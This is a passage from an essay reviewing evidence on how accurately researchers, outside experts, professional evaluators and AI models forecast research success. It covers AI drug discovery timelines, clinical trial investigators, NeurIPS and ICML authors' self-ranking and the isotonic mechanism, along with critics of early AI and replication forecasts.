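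Insilico Medicine has the best trial results of the three companies. It used AI to choose a target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design the drug rentosertib. In a 12-week Phase II trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air at the end of the trial than at the start, while those on placebo lost about 20 millilitres. But only 18 patients took the highest dose, so the true effect could be much smaller.

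Insilico's forecast for the start of its next trial was also accurate, though easy to make. In July 2026 it registered a Phase III trial with 320 patients and an estimated start of 30 August, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026*. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had received a dose. At the average rates for drugs entering Phase III, rentosertib would have about a 50% chance of approval (0.55 × 0.918). Its chance is probably somewhat lower because its Phase II trial was small and respiratory drugs have a poor record.

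The announcement also called this the world's first Phase III trial of a "Generative AI-Driven Innovative Drug". That is doubtful, because IntuitionLabs notes that Generate:Biomedicines had started a Phase III trial in severe asthma of an antibody engineered with AI nine months earlier. Insilico could reply that its AI had chosen the target as well as the molecule, but it didn't make that distinction in the headline.

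Isomorphic Labs, which Demis Hassabis founded in 2021 to build on DeepMind's work on protein structure, has been less accurate in predicting dates. In January 2025 he said the company would "hopefully" be testing AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of the year, according to Bloomberg Law's *DeepMind’s Hassabis Sees AI-Designed Drug Trials This Year* (2025). He also wanted to shorten drug discovery from a decade or more to "weeks or months". A year later he expected the first trials by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026).

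In May 2026 Hassabis said he "misspoke" in 2025 and had meant pre-clinical trials, the laboratory and animal tests that come before human ones (Quartz, 2026). Isomorphic had begun those, so on this account the forecast was close to correct. He could have confused the two terms in a panel discussion, but the original statement was clear, and news reports described the new date he gave in January 2026 as a delay. As with Helion's reworded fusion milestone, a fair scorer has to use the 2025 wording and count a miss, though "hopefully" suggests that Hassabis was not very confident.

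The second deadline is the end of December 2026. On 17 November Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding, and Hassabis said the money would help drive the first programmes "towards clinical trials". The company did not say which drug would go first or when, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) points out. A trial could still start in time, but a second missed deadline looks more likely.

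It is too early to judge AI drug discovery by its lack of approved drugs. Even if DSP-1181 had succeeded at every stage, it would have reached the market between 2028 and 2030 on an ordinary timetable. Success rates in the early trial phases are more useful and somewhat encouraging. Dubach cites a 2024 analysis in which AI-discovered molecules passed Phase I 80–90% of the time. Roland gives a Phase I success rate of 75% for AI-assisted programmes at small companies, substantially higher than the rate at similar companies without AI. In Phase II the two groups did about equally well. Roland warns that the AI group is small, and there are still too few Phase III results to compare.

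If AI raised the Phase I rate from 47.3% to 75% and changed nothing else, the overall chance of approval would rise from 6.7% to 10.6%. That would be very valuable, but far short of the transformation the companies' founders have described. ProMarket gives a plausible reason why AI might help less after Phase I. A drug can fail because the molecule is poor or because the theory of the disease behind it is wrong, and AI has so far helped much more with molecules. Better molecules are safer and easier to absorb, which helps in Phase I, but in Phase II even an excellent molecule will fail if its target has little to do with the disease.

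The FDA is due to decide early in 2027 on zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that could become the first approval for AI drug discovery. The decision may not settle any forecasts about AI, however. AIAIAI.FYI notes that Nimbus, which discovered the drug, used physics-based simulation as well as machine learning, and that there is no agreed standard for calling a drug AI-discovered.

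## Probabilities that researchers gave for their own projects

A trial's design is weak evidence of what the people running it privately expect, so Benjamin and colleagues asked people in charge of trials for probabilities.

### Clinical trials

Between September 2013 and April 2017 they searched ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of trials, every month for new trials that had not started recruiting. They emailed the lead investigators of 4,443 trials, asking each about a single trial, and 740 replied. The investigators gave the probability of three events:

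- The trial would find a statistically significant benefit on its main outcome.
- It would recruit as many patients as planned.
- It would finish by the date in the register.

| Event | Trials scored | Mean forecast | How often it happened | Brier score | Brier score using a base rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
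| Finishing on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.55 |

The investigators predicted whether results would be positive no better than the base rate from other trials, which was 48.3%. Their predictions about recruitment and finishing on time were far worse than the base rates from other trials, which were 54.0% and 27.3%, and also worse than saying 50% every time.

The investigators' timing forecasts had almost no predictive value. Of the trials they thought would probably finish on time, 14% did, hardly more than the 13.4% of all trials. A forecast of no chance for every trial would have scored 0.13. The test was strict, since it counted a trial that finished a day late as late, but the investigators were forecasting whether they would meet dates they had published themselves.

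The investigators were much better at predicting whether the treatment would work than at predicting patient recruitment and scheduling, which are mostly grind, in Armstrong and colleagues' sense.

### Why a good ranking earned a poor score

The forecasts for positive results ranked a successful trial above an unsuccessful one about three times out of four (an AUC of 0.76), yet they scored no better than a constant 50%. This can happen because a Brier score combines three quantities:

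Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + b(1 − b)

b is the share of trials that succeeded, and b(1 − b) is the score from forecasting b for every trial. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between a forecast and the success rate of the trials given that forecast. Resolution measures how much success rates differ between trials with high and low forecasts, so forecasters score better when they can tell trials apart.

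For positive results, b(1 − b) is 0.245, and Benjamin and colleagues measured miscalibration at 0.064. Since the Brier score was 0.25, resolution must have been about 0.06. The investigators' ability to tell trials apart improved their score by about as much as miscalibration worsened it. If they had ranked the trials in the same order but given perfectly calibrated probabilities, they would have scored about 0.19.

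Subtracting 16 points from every forecast would remove the average overstatement but improve the score only to about 0.22. Many forecasts were also too extreme. More than a fifth of investigators gave a positive result a probability of 90% or more, and 15% gave it 10% or less. Benjamin and colleagues point out that a trial designed with 80% power and a realistic expected effect rarely justifies a forecast above 80%.

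Correcting the probabilities would not have made the timing forecasts useful in the same way. Removing their miscalibration of 0.406 would lower the score from 0.52 to 0.11, but giving every trial the true rate of 13.4% would score 0.12. The forecasts' ranking of the trials therefore contained almost no information.

### Who replied, and which trials had results

Only 16.7% of the investigators replied. Their publication records were similar to those of a random sample of 100 who didn't, but the 104 trials with results tended to be larger and were more often randomised. Only 12% of these trials were for cancer, compared with 43% of the non-respondents' trials. Trials that report early have probably also run more smoothly. When Benjamin and colleagues rescored the recruitment and timing forecasts using only those 104 trials, they looked somewhat more accurate. The investigators whose results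 were still missing may therefore have been even more overconfident about their treatments.

With so few results, the Brier score of 0.25 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.30, so the investigators could have done modestly better than always giving 50%, or clearly worse. They had no reward for accuracy and may have felt they ought to sound confident about their own trials, so even these private probabilities may not be quite what they believed.

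### Authors at a machine learning conference

Machine learning researchers get an answer much sooner. Their main conferences review full papers, as journals do in other fields, and decide within about four months. *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of everyone who submitted a paper in 2021 to NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences. Authors gave 9,907 forecasts covering 6,278 of the 9,034 papers.

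The median forecast was a 70% chance of acceptance and the mean was 67.7%, but NeurIPS accepted only 25.8% of papers. Authors gave these forecasts even though the question included the conference's acceptance rate over the previous four years, which was about 21%. More than 5% of forecasts were 100%.

Forecasts up to about 35% matched the acceptance rate well. Above that, the acceptance rate did not rise with the forecast, so papers whose authors said 90% were accepted no more often than papers whose authors said 50%. Fewer than 15% of forecasts were below 40%, so few were in the range where forecasts matched the acceptance rate.

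Rastogi and colleagues give Brier scores for several groups of authors. Those with experience of judging other people's papers did better than the rest, with scores of 0.33 for authors the conference had invited to supervise reviewers and 0.36 for those invited to review. Men scored 0.40 and women 0.44. All of these scores are worse than the 0.25 an author would get by always saying 50%, and much worse than the 0.19 for always saying 25%.

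The same authors were better at ranking their own papers. When NeurIPS accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the accepted paper higher 66% of the time. Ordering the papers by the probabilities the author had given them was about as accurate.

So the probabilities helped rank one author's papers, even though the high ones were nearly useless for comparing papers by different authors. We would expect this if some authors are much more optimistic than others. Suppose one author adds 40 percentage points to every true probability and another adds 10. The first author gives 80% to a paper with a true chance of 40%, and the second gives 60% to a paper with a true chance of 50%. The weaker paper then looks stronger, but each author's own papers stay in the right order.

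### How much there is to know about a paper

Co-authors who ranked the same two papers disagreed 32% of the time, about as often as authors disagreed with the conference. If every pair of papers has a true order and co-authors make independent mistakes, each would be right about 80% of the time, since 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Rastogi and colleagues suggest instead that it may be impossible to rank papers objectively. Co-authors disagreed less than the 50% expected from random guessing, so they clearly share some view of their papers, but that view could be wrong.

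Acceptance is a noisy measure of merit too. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment at the same conference in which two independent committees both reviewed 882 papers. The committees disagreed about 23% of the papers, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, by the same researchers, reports that in 50 cases authors replied only to the committee that had given them higher scores, which may have slightly exaggerated the inconsistency.

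A paper that one committee accepted had a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, and a paper that one committee rejected had a 15% chance. Even someone who knew the first committee's decision would therefore seldom have been justified in forecasting a 70% chance of acceptance. Forecasts of 49% and 15% would have had a Brier score of about 0.15, compared with 0.18 for giving every paper the base rate. Authors could hardly have done much better than the base rate, however well they understood their work.

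Some of the authors' ranking errors are therefore due to the committees' inconsistency. But that inconsistency can't explain why the forecasts were so high on average. Even if the committees had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, a well-calibrated author would have forecast a 25% chance of acceptance.

The forecasts covered only 26.7% of the possible author-paper pairs, so low response is a concern here as well. However, 27% of the forecasts were for papers that NeurIPS accepted, so the authors who answered were about as successful as the rest. The organisers promised that reviewers would not see the answers, but some authors may have exaggerated in case reviewers saw them anyway.

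### Ranking papers at ICML

For *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected rankings from 1,342 authors who had each submitted more than one paper to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Just after the deadline, these authors ranked their own papers by quality, knowing that the rankings would not affect decisions. The rankings covered 2,592 papers.

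ICML accepted 38% of the papers that authors ranked first and 26% of those they ranked last. The difference in review scores was small (4.80 against 4.50 on a ten-point scale) but far too consistent to be due to chance.

The authors also estimated the probability that reviewers would score the paper they ranked last at least as highly as the one they ranked first. Their average answer was 36.6%, and it happened 42.2% of the time, so they were overconfident by only about six points. The authors at NeurIPS had overestimated their chances of acceptance by 42 points. The two questions differ in difficulty, but a ranking also leaves less room for optimism, because an author can move one paper up only by moving another down.

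### The isotonic mechanism

Weijie Su, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, had already proposed a way to combine authors' rankings with reviewers' scores in *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* (2021). He called it the *isotonic mechanism*, where "isotonic" means order-preserving. Suppose an author submits papers A, B and C:

1. Before seeing any reviews, the author ranks A first, B second and C third.
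2. The reviewers give A a 5, B a 7 and C a 3.
3. The conference compares neighbours in the author's order. B has beaten A, which contradicts the ranking, so both papers get their average, 6.
4. The scores are now 6, 6 and 3. These fit the ranking, since ties are allowed, so the conference stops.

If C had scored 9 instead of 3, it would still have been ahead of the other two after step 3, and the conference would have averaged all three papers to 7. In every case, the result is the set of scores that fits the ranking with the smallest total squared change. In the first example, the new scores a, b and c minimise

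(a − 5)² + (b − 7)² + (c − 3)², with a ≥ b ≥ c

The author's scores always add up to the same total (15 in the first example), so no ranking can raise all of them. Su (2022), in *A Truthful Owner-Assisted Scoring Mechanism*, points out that if a conference asked for exact scores, an author would have a reason to overstate every one. He proved that, under his assumptions, a full ranking is the most detailed information a conference can count on authors to give honestly.

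Honest ranking gives the author the highest expected payoff if:

- the author knows the true order of the papers and ranks them before seeing the scores
- errors in the reviewers' scores follow the same pattern for every paper
- the author's payoff is the sum of the payoffs from each paper, and each extra point on a paper is worth at least as much as the one before

The third condition is the easiest to break. Suppose papers A, B and C deserve scores of 7, 5 and 3, and the reviewers make no mistakes. An honest ranking leaves those scores unchanged, while swapping A and B in the ranking changes them to 6, 6 and 3. If the payoff from each paper is the square of its score, the author gets 49 + 25 + 9 = 83 by ranking honestly and 36 + 36 + 9 = 81 by lying. But if the conference accepts every paper that scores at least 6, and the author only wants as many acceptances as possible, the author does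 better by lying, because two papers are accepted instead of one.

Several statisticians and computer scientists raised this problem in published comments on the ICML experiment. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rejoinder*, accept that the concern is valid and that professors may also favour papers by students about to look for jobs. *From Authors to Reviewers* (2025) adds that because the conferences are annual, authors can try different ranking strategies and learn which ones work. The third condition is more realistic near the top of the scale, because a best paper award helps a paper much more than a better slot in the programme. Wen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism*, propose using the mechanism to help choose award winners.

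Most papers also have several authors, whose rankings can conflict. The simplest solution is to run the mechanism once for each author and average the results, but Su and colleagues acknowledge that honesty may then no longer be the best policy. Two more complicated methods keep honesty the best policy under certain conditions. ICML still chose simple averaging when it adopted the mechanism in 2026, because averaging had reduced errors the most in earlier tests, according to Su and Su's *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*.

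In those tests the researchers took one reviewer's score for each paper, adjusted it with the authors' rankings, and checked whether the result was closer to the average of the other reviewers' scores. The average squared error fell by 19 to 23%, depending on how they combined co-authors' rankings. This is weaker evidence than it seems that authors know which of their papers are better, because the adjustment averages noisy scores, which makes them more accurate even when the ranking is worthless. If two papers were equally good, ranking them by tossing a coin would remove a quarter of the reviewers' squared error. The difference in acceptance rates is better evidence of what authors know.

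ICML uses the rankings cautiously. The people overseeing a paper's reviews see roughly how far the authors' rankings would move its score, but not in which direction, and can ask for another review. In May 2026 Su and colleagues said that a randomised experiment on the new policy was under way. An independent test would also be useful, because Su is judging his own research agenda: he invented the mechanism, led most of the tests of it and was in charge of the policy at ICML 2026.

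### Do the rankings predict citations?

Reviewers' opinions are a limited test of whether authors can recognise their best work, so Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, counted citations over 16 months for 1,527 of the papers from the 2023 experiment. The table gives the papers' average citations when sorted by authors' rankings or by final review scores.

| Papers | Author's first choice | Author's last choice | Author's highest-scored | Author's lowest-scored |
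|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.4 | 13.8 | 25.6 | 17.6 |
| Rejected | 12.4 | 6.4 | 10.0 | 9.2 |

Authors' first choices received about twice as many citations as their last choices, but a few highly cited papers produced most of the difference. Among accepted papers, the median first choice had 8 citations and the median last choice had 6. Among rejected papers, the medians were 3 and 2. The rankings seem more useful for finding the rare highly cited paper than for comparing two ordinary ones. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had been ranked first by at least one author, although 14 of the 22 also had the highest review score among an author's papers.

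Su and colleagues conclude that authors' rankings predict citations better than review scores do. For accepted papers, this seems to depend on a single paper with 979 citations, which its authors ranked first but reviewers scored below the authors' other submissions. Because the comparison covers 280 authors, that paper adds about 3.5 citations to both the average for first choices and the average for lowest-scored papers. Without it, the gap between top and bottom papers would be roughly 10 citations for authors' rankings and 11 for review scores. The conclusion is much safer for rejected papers, where the gap is 6 citations for authors' rankings and less than 1 for review scores, and no single paper has enough citations to explain the difference.

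As with Moore's forecast for chips, authors' own efforts may also have helped make their rankings come true. The typical paper had been online since March, four months before the conference, and authors could have been promoting their favourites all that time. Su and colleagues still found the gap after excluding self-citations, and first and last choices had appeared online at about the same time. They argue that publicity at the conference can't be the cause, since the gap was already there in the following two months, too soon for most new papers to reflect that publicity. This doesn't rule out the effect of earlier promotion.

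### From single projects to whole agendas

In all of these studies, researchers' probabilities were too high, but their rankings were somewhat informative about which projects would succeed. The trial investigators and NeurIPS authors put between two-thirds and three-quarters of pairs in the right order. Someone who used a NeurIPS author's ranking to choose between two papers would still have picked the wrong one a third of the time. The trial investigators could hardly tell, however, which trials would finish on time.

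Many machine learning researchers submit papers every year and soon learn whether they were accepted, yet they still overestimated their chances almost threefold. There is little reason to expect the leaders of decades-long agendas to be better calibrated, since someone who leads a fusion programme may wait an entire career to learn whether it worked.

Small errors can also multiply. Suppose an agenda needs five separate results, and its leader is as overconfident about each as the investigators were about positive trials. The chance that all five succeed is 7.5% at the forecast rate of 59.6%, but 1.5% at the actual rate of 43.3%, so the leader would overstate it about fivefold.

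However, researchers with a long agenda can try again or change their method after a failure, which a single trial doesn't allow. Simon and Newell were right that a computer could win at chess, though it took decades longer than they predicted. The trial results are therefore more useful for judging an agenda's predicted dates than for judging whether it will ever succeed.

Rankings are harder to apply to agendas because most researchers with an agenda have only one. They can rank the problems within it, as MIRI in effect did when it forecast its progress on five problems in each of three years. In 16 pairs of problems from the same year, both the forecasts and the later grades differed, and MIRI ranked 11 of those pairs (69%) correctly. That is close to the result for NeurIPS authors, although MIRI graded its own progress.

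A ranking of one researcher's projects also can't show how they compare with anyone else's, which limits its use in grant decisions. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) makes a similar point about ICML's policy, which can't correct for reviewers in one research area being harsher than those in another. A laser fusion team might rank its own target designs accurately, but its ranking would not help a funder choose between lasers and tokamaks.

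## Whether outsiders judge better

A funder who distrusts a researcher's own forecast needs another one, which helps only if it is more accurate. Someone with no stake in a project may still judge it badly. Critics, other experts in the field, professional evaluators and AI models have all made such forecasts, and enough time has passed to score some of them.

### Two critics of artificial intelligence

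Dreyfus, the philosopher who attacked AI in 1965, predicted that its early progress would stall because the remaining problems depended on context and ambiguity. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he sorted intelligent activities by how well computers could do them. In his view, programs could handle memorised associations and simple games, but only part of what chess and go require. He held that they could not translate ordinary language or recognise badly distorted patterns, because nobody could write down rules for doing so.

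James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluid flow, reviewed AI research for Britain's Science Research Council in *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (1973). He blamed the field's disappointments largely on the "combinatorial explosion", the same growth in possibilities that Shannon had calculated for chess. He expected that over the next 25 years useful automation would merge into engineering, and computer models of the brain into biology and psychology, leaving little for a general science of AI.

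| Critic | Claim | How it fared |
|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus | Early progress would stall | Right within a few years |
| Dreyfus | Good chess programs were a long way off | Right about champions until the 1990s |
| Dreyfus | Computers could not cope with ambiguous language | Mostly right until the 2010s, then wrong |
| Dreyfus | Intelligence would need non-digital machines | Wrong |
| Lighthill | The combinatorial explosion would defeat general programs | Right about programs that relied on search |
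| Lighthill | AI would split up by the late 1990s | Partly right until about 2020, then wrong |

Dreyfus judged timing much better than the founders of AI did. If he had given each of Simon and Newell's four predictions a 10% chance of coming true by 1967, his Brier score would have been 0.01, against 0.36 for someone who gave each 60%. He judged feasibility worse than they did. *AI prediction case study 2*, a web version of part of Armstrong and colleagues' analysis, quotes his warning that "the boundary may be near" and his advice to think about "non-digital automata" in the long run. He later said he had never called AI's achievements impossible, but his 1965 paper strongly suggests he expected a limit.

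Both critics had good arguments against programs built from hand-written rules, but both also applied their conclusions to digital computers or to AI in general. Neural networks running on ordinary digital chips later did most of what Dreyfus had thought such machines couldn't do. By the late 1980s, Dreyfus himself was more hopeful about neural networks than about the programs he had attacked.

Lighthill's report also affected the outcome it predicted. The Science Research Council cut its support for AI soon afterwards, so the slow progress in Britain over the next few years is poor evidence that he was right. The government resumed large-scale funding of the field in 1983.

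It would have been hard to know in 1965 that Dreyfus should be taken seriously. He had no background in computing, and he contradicted nearly everyone who had one. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that by all reasonable measures the Dartmouth proposal should have been more reliable than his paper, yet his paper turned out to be the more reliable one. He did know the AI literature well and made claims specific enough to test, but Armstrong and colleagues consider these only weak evidence in his favour.

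A commenter on the case study compared Dreyfus to a stopped clock because he always predicted failure. At Chancellor's success rates, a critic who predicted failure for every drug entering Phase I would be right 93% of the time without knowing anything about drugs. Someone pointed out in reply that Dreyfus also got the reasons right. That is a fair defence, but readers usually can't tell which reasons were good until afterwards, so a critic who has sometimes predicted success is much easier to assess.

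### Doctors forecasting other people's trials

Experts in a field who don't work on a given project still know far more about it than Dreyfus knew about computing. In *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?* (2021), Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues asked 137 cancer specialists about five current trials in their own specialty (lung, colorectal or genitourinary cancer). On average, the specialists gave the trials a 34% chance of success, and 40% succeeded.

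That average was close, but the specialists could hardly tell which trials would succeed. The first row of the table covers the lead investigators who forecast their own trials, and the last two rows cover a later experiment.

| Forecasters | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators, own trials | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Oncologists, individually | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Oncologists, forecasts combined | 0.25 | 0.43 |
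| Blood and breast cancer experts, no feedback | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| Blood and breast cancer experts, with feedback | 0.21 | 0.73 |

The oncologists did slightly better than someone choosing probabilities at random, who would score 0.33, but worse than someone saying 50% every time. An algorithm that used base rates scored 0.19. Giving every trial a 40% chance would have scored 0.24, so the algorithm must have given some trials higher chances than others, and done so more successfully than the oncologists.

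Jonathan Kimmelman of McGill University, whose group ran these studies, presented some of its research in 2018. Clinical Research News' *Experts Struggle To Predict Trial Outcomes* (2018) reported that experts tended to be too pessimistic. The oncologists were only slightly too pessimistic. If there were 15 trials in all, six succeeded, and one fewer success would have removed the difference. Still, the oncologists clearly didn't share the lead investigators' optimism.

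Kimmelman's group then tested whether practice would help. In *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results* (2023), Doussau, Kane and colleagues recruited 148 experts on breast cancer, leukaemia and lymphoma. Half of them, chosen at random, first forecast the results of five recently finished trials and learned how accurate they had been. The full group then made 1,217 forecasts for 25 trials that were still running.

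The feedback made no clear difference (p = 0.51), which isn't very surprising, since five results are too few to show much about anyone's calibration. Both groups did significantly better than saying 50% every time. They ranked trials nearly as well as the investigators had ranked theirs, and their miscalibration was 0.01, compared with 0.064 for the investigators. Outside experts therefore seem about as able as insiders to tell good trials from bad ones, and less prone to excessive optimism.

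This comparison isn't entirely fair to either side. The investigators' trials covered many diseases and every phase, which may have made some trials easy to rank, whereas the outside experts had to compare trials within a specialty. The oncologists' poor result also shows how much such scores depend on a few trials. The 95% confidence interval for their combined forecasts runs from 0.16, which would be very good, to 0.36, which would be very poor.

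In *Wisdom of the expert crowd prediction of response*, Atanasov, Diamantaras and colleagues compared insiders and outsiders on the same trials. They asked neurologists about three major trials, in stroke, multiple sclerosis and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, that were due to close within six months. The neurologists showed little skill, and co-investigators on the trials were no more optimistic about the treatments than independent experts, as Benjamin and colleagues note in their paper on lead investigators. Three trials can't settle much, but the result is a reason not to assume that everyone attached to a project shares its leader's optimism.

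### Cancer biologists forecasting replications

Outside experts can also be far too optimistic. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology tried to repeat prominent laboratory experiments using methods fixed in advance. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, asked 138 experts and 58 trainees about the project's first six mouse studies. On average, they gave a 75% chance that a study would again find a statistically significant effect, and a 50% chance that the effect would be as large as in the original study. Results from five of the six studies were available when the paper appeared, and none had met either criterion. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.40, where lower is better and answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

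Knowing more about the topic seemed to make forecasts slightly worse. The researchers chose experts who had cited an original study or published similar work. On the question of significance, these experts scored worse on the studies that had led to their selection (0.61) than on the others (0.52), though the difference could be due to chance. More confident forecasters were also less accurate. Experts with more highly cited publications did better, mainly because they were more sceptical.

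Because all five studies failed, the forecasters' scores depended only on how pessimistic they were. Someone who gave every study a 0% chance of success would have scored a perfect 0 without reading any of them. Taylor Sells, a second-year graduate student and one of the best forecasters, said in KCUR's *Scientists Are Not So Hot At Predicting Which Cancer Studies Will Succeed* that she had no special insight into the experiments and had just been very sceptical. The study therefore shows that these scientists expected too many successes, but not whether they could tell a solid result from a weak one.

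The failed replications may also be weaker evidence against the original science than they seem. Kimmelman suggested that the forecasters might have trusted the original results too much, or might have underestimated how hard it is for another laboratory to repeat a method. Two of the replications were so hard to interpret that they hardly count against the original results.

People do better in the social and behavioural sciences. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* reports that, in earlier research, groups predicted replications there quite well. In one set of psychology studies, individual researchers' forecasts did not significantly predict the results. A prediction market, in which researchers bet against each other on the same studies, was more accurate. In economics, the individual forecasts did better than the market.

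### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a related pattern in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance. He suggested that confidence in a technology depends on distance from the people who produce the evidence for it. The engineers who measured a missile's accuracy knew how many assumptions the figure rested on. Managers and officers who were committed to the programme, but only used the figure, were much surer of it. People outside the programme, or committed to a rival weapon, had serious doubts. MacKenzie called this pattern the *certainty trough*, because uncertainty is lowest at the middle distance.

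The survey on the cancer replications fits this idea fairly well, since people who had cited a study or worked on something similar were more optimistic about it than those further away. But the survey didn't ask the original scientists, so it tests only part of the idea. The lead investigators of clinical trials, who were closest to their projects, were surer than outside experts, which is the opposite of what the trough would suggest.

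MacKenzie was writing mainly about certainty in existing knowledge, which is different from a forecast of success. An engineer can know every weakness in today's results and still believe that five more years of work will remove them. The leaders of the laser fusion programme, for example, announced a deadline for ignition despite private doubts about the simulations.

MacKenzie drew his curve as a rough sketch, and some later research contradicts it. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen, who interviewed climate scientists in the 1990s, found that people who built climate models could become too attached to them to see their faults, while some scientists who worked with observations were more critical. The curve therefore doesn't reliably predict who will be overconfident, but it is a good reason not to treat a project's managers, sponsors or investors as independent judges just because they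 don't work in the laboratory.

### Grading inventions

Professional evaluators have a better record than most experts, at least when they judge many similar projects. Since 1976 a Canadian service, the Inventor's Assistance Program, has assessed inventions for people who hope to sell them. Its staff rate each invention on 37 criteria, such as whether it will work and whether anyone will want it, and combine the ratings into a grade from A to E. More than 70% of inventions get a D or an E, which is a recommendation to stop.

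The economist Thomas Åstebro followed 1,091 of these inventions in *The Return to Independent Invention* (2003). Only 75, about 7%, reached the market. Of those, 60% lost money, while six returned more than 1,400%. Of the 411 inventions given the lowest grade, only five reached the market and none succeeded commercially, according to Åstebro's figures as cited by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011).

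Inventors giving up after a low grade probably explains some of the difference in success rates, but not most of it. About half of the inventors who got a D or an E carried on, and Kahneman reports that on average they doubled their losses before stopping. If half of the 411 continued, only about 2.4% of that half reached the market, a third of the rate for all inventions.

The evaluators were also strict with low grades, but they don't seem to have given the lowest grade to any of the biggest winners. This matters because when a few inventions earn most of the money, an evaluator who rejects nearly everything can be right almost every time and still do great harm by rejecting one of those few. Åstebro and Samir Elhedhli later found that counting an invention's good and bad ratings correctly predicted 86% of outcomes in a separate sample, although predicting failure every time would also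 do well when so few inventions reach the market.

These evaluators had seen thousands of inventions and used the same criteria for each. Most of the inventions were also modest products with existing markets. Nobody has assessed thousands of approaches to fusion or AI alignment, so a panel grading such agendas can use the service's checklist but will lack its evaluators' experience.

### Superforecasters and AI experts

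*Superforecasters* are people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, usually without being specialists in the subjects they forecast. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 of them and 80 experts on global risks to forecast events over the following years and decades. The participants exchanged arguments in teams and could revise their forecasts.

By the middle of 2025, enough questions had resolved for the institute to compare the groups. Neither was clearly more accurate overall, and both had greatly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, and AI experts gave 24.6%, on questions about AI performance on three tests of knowledge, mathematics and reading, and about whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. If each question is treated as a yes-or-no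 event, the Brier scores (lower is better) are about 0.8 for the superforecasters and 0.6 for the experts, which are both very poor.

For the Olympiad alone, the superforecasters put the probability at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and then adjust. That works well when the future resembles the past, but AI was improving much faster than its history suggested. Both groups expected too much progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology.

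Four questions about one fast-moving field are a small sample, and the institute highlighted them partly because the results were so surprising. Still, the results agree with the surveys in which AI researchers expected far slower progress in mathematics than occurred. Outsiders were less likely than company leaders to overestimate AI progress in the 2020s, but they often underestimated it.

### AI models as judges

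AI models are now nearly as accurate as professional forecasters on general questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the forecasting site Metaculus compared ten of its professionals with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by 20 points. A team of all 274 AI systems did worse than the team of ten, losing to the professionals by 12 points.

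Forecasting research results is harder, but models can learn to do it when there are enough past results to train on. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen, Chenglei Si and colleagues took pairs of ideas from published AI papers and asked which had performed better in experiments. A model they trained on 6,000 such pairs chose correctly 64.4% of the time in language research, while human experts chose correctly 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. On a larger test covering more areas, the model reached 77%. Models without this training also did no better than chance, including some more advanced ones.

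Ideas for AI safety research seldom have a score that everyone accepts, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compares models with human opinion. An AI model wrote research proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them alone, discussed them in pairs and then revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher felt strongly confident and gave the two proposals clearly different scores.

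The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time, and most others were close to the 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. The figure is 83% in a stricter comparison that uses only the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents but scored near chance here, so general ability doesn't seem to carry over reliably to this task.

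Part of the problem may be easy to fix. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. On those 18, the models tended to prefer the proposal that answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to. Baig and colleagues found that hiding the question raised the models' agreement on these pairs by 17 percentage points.

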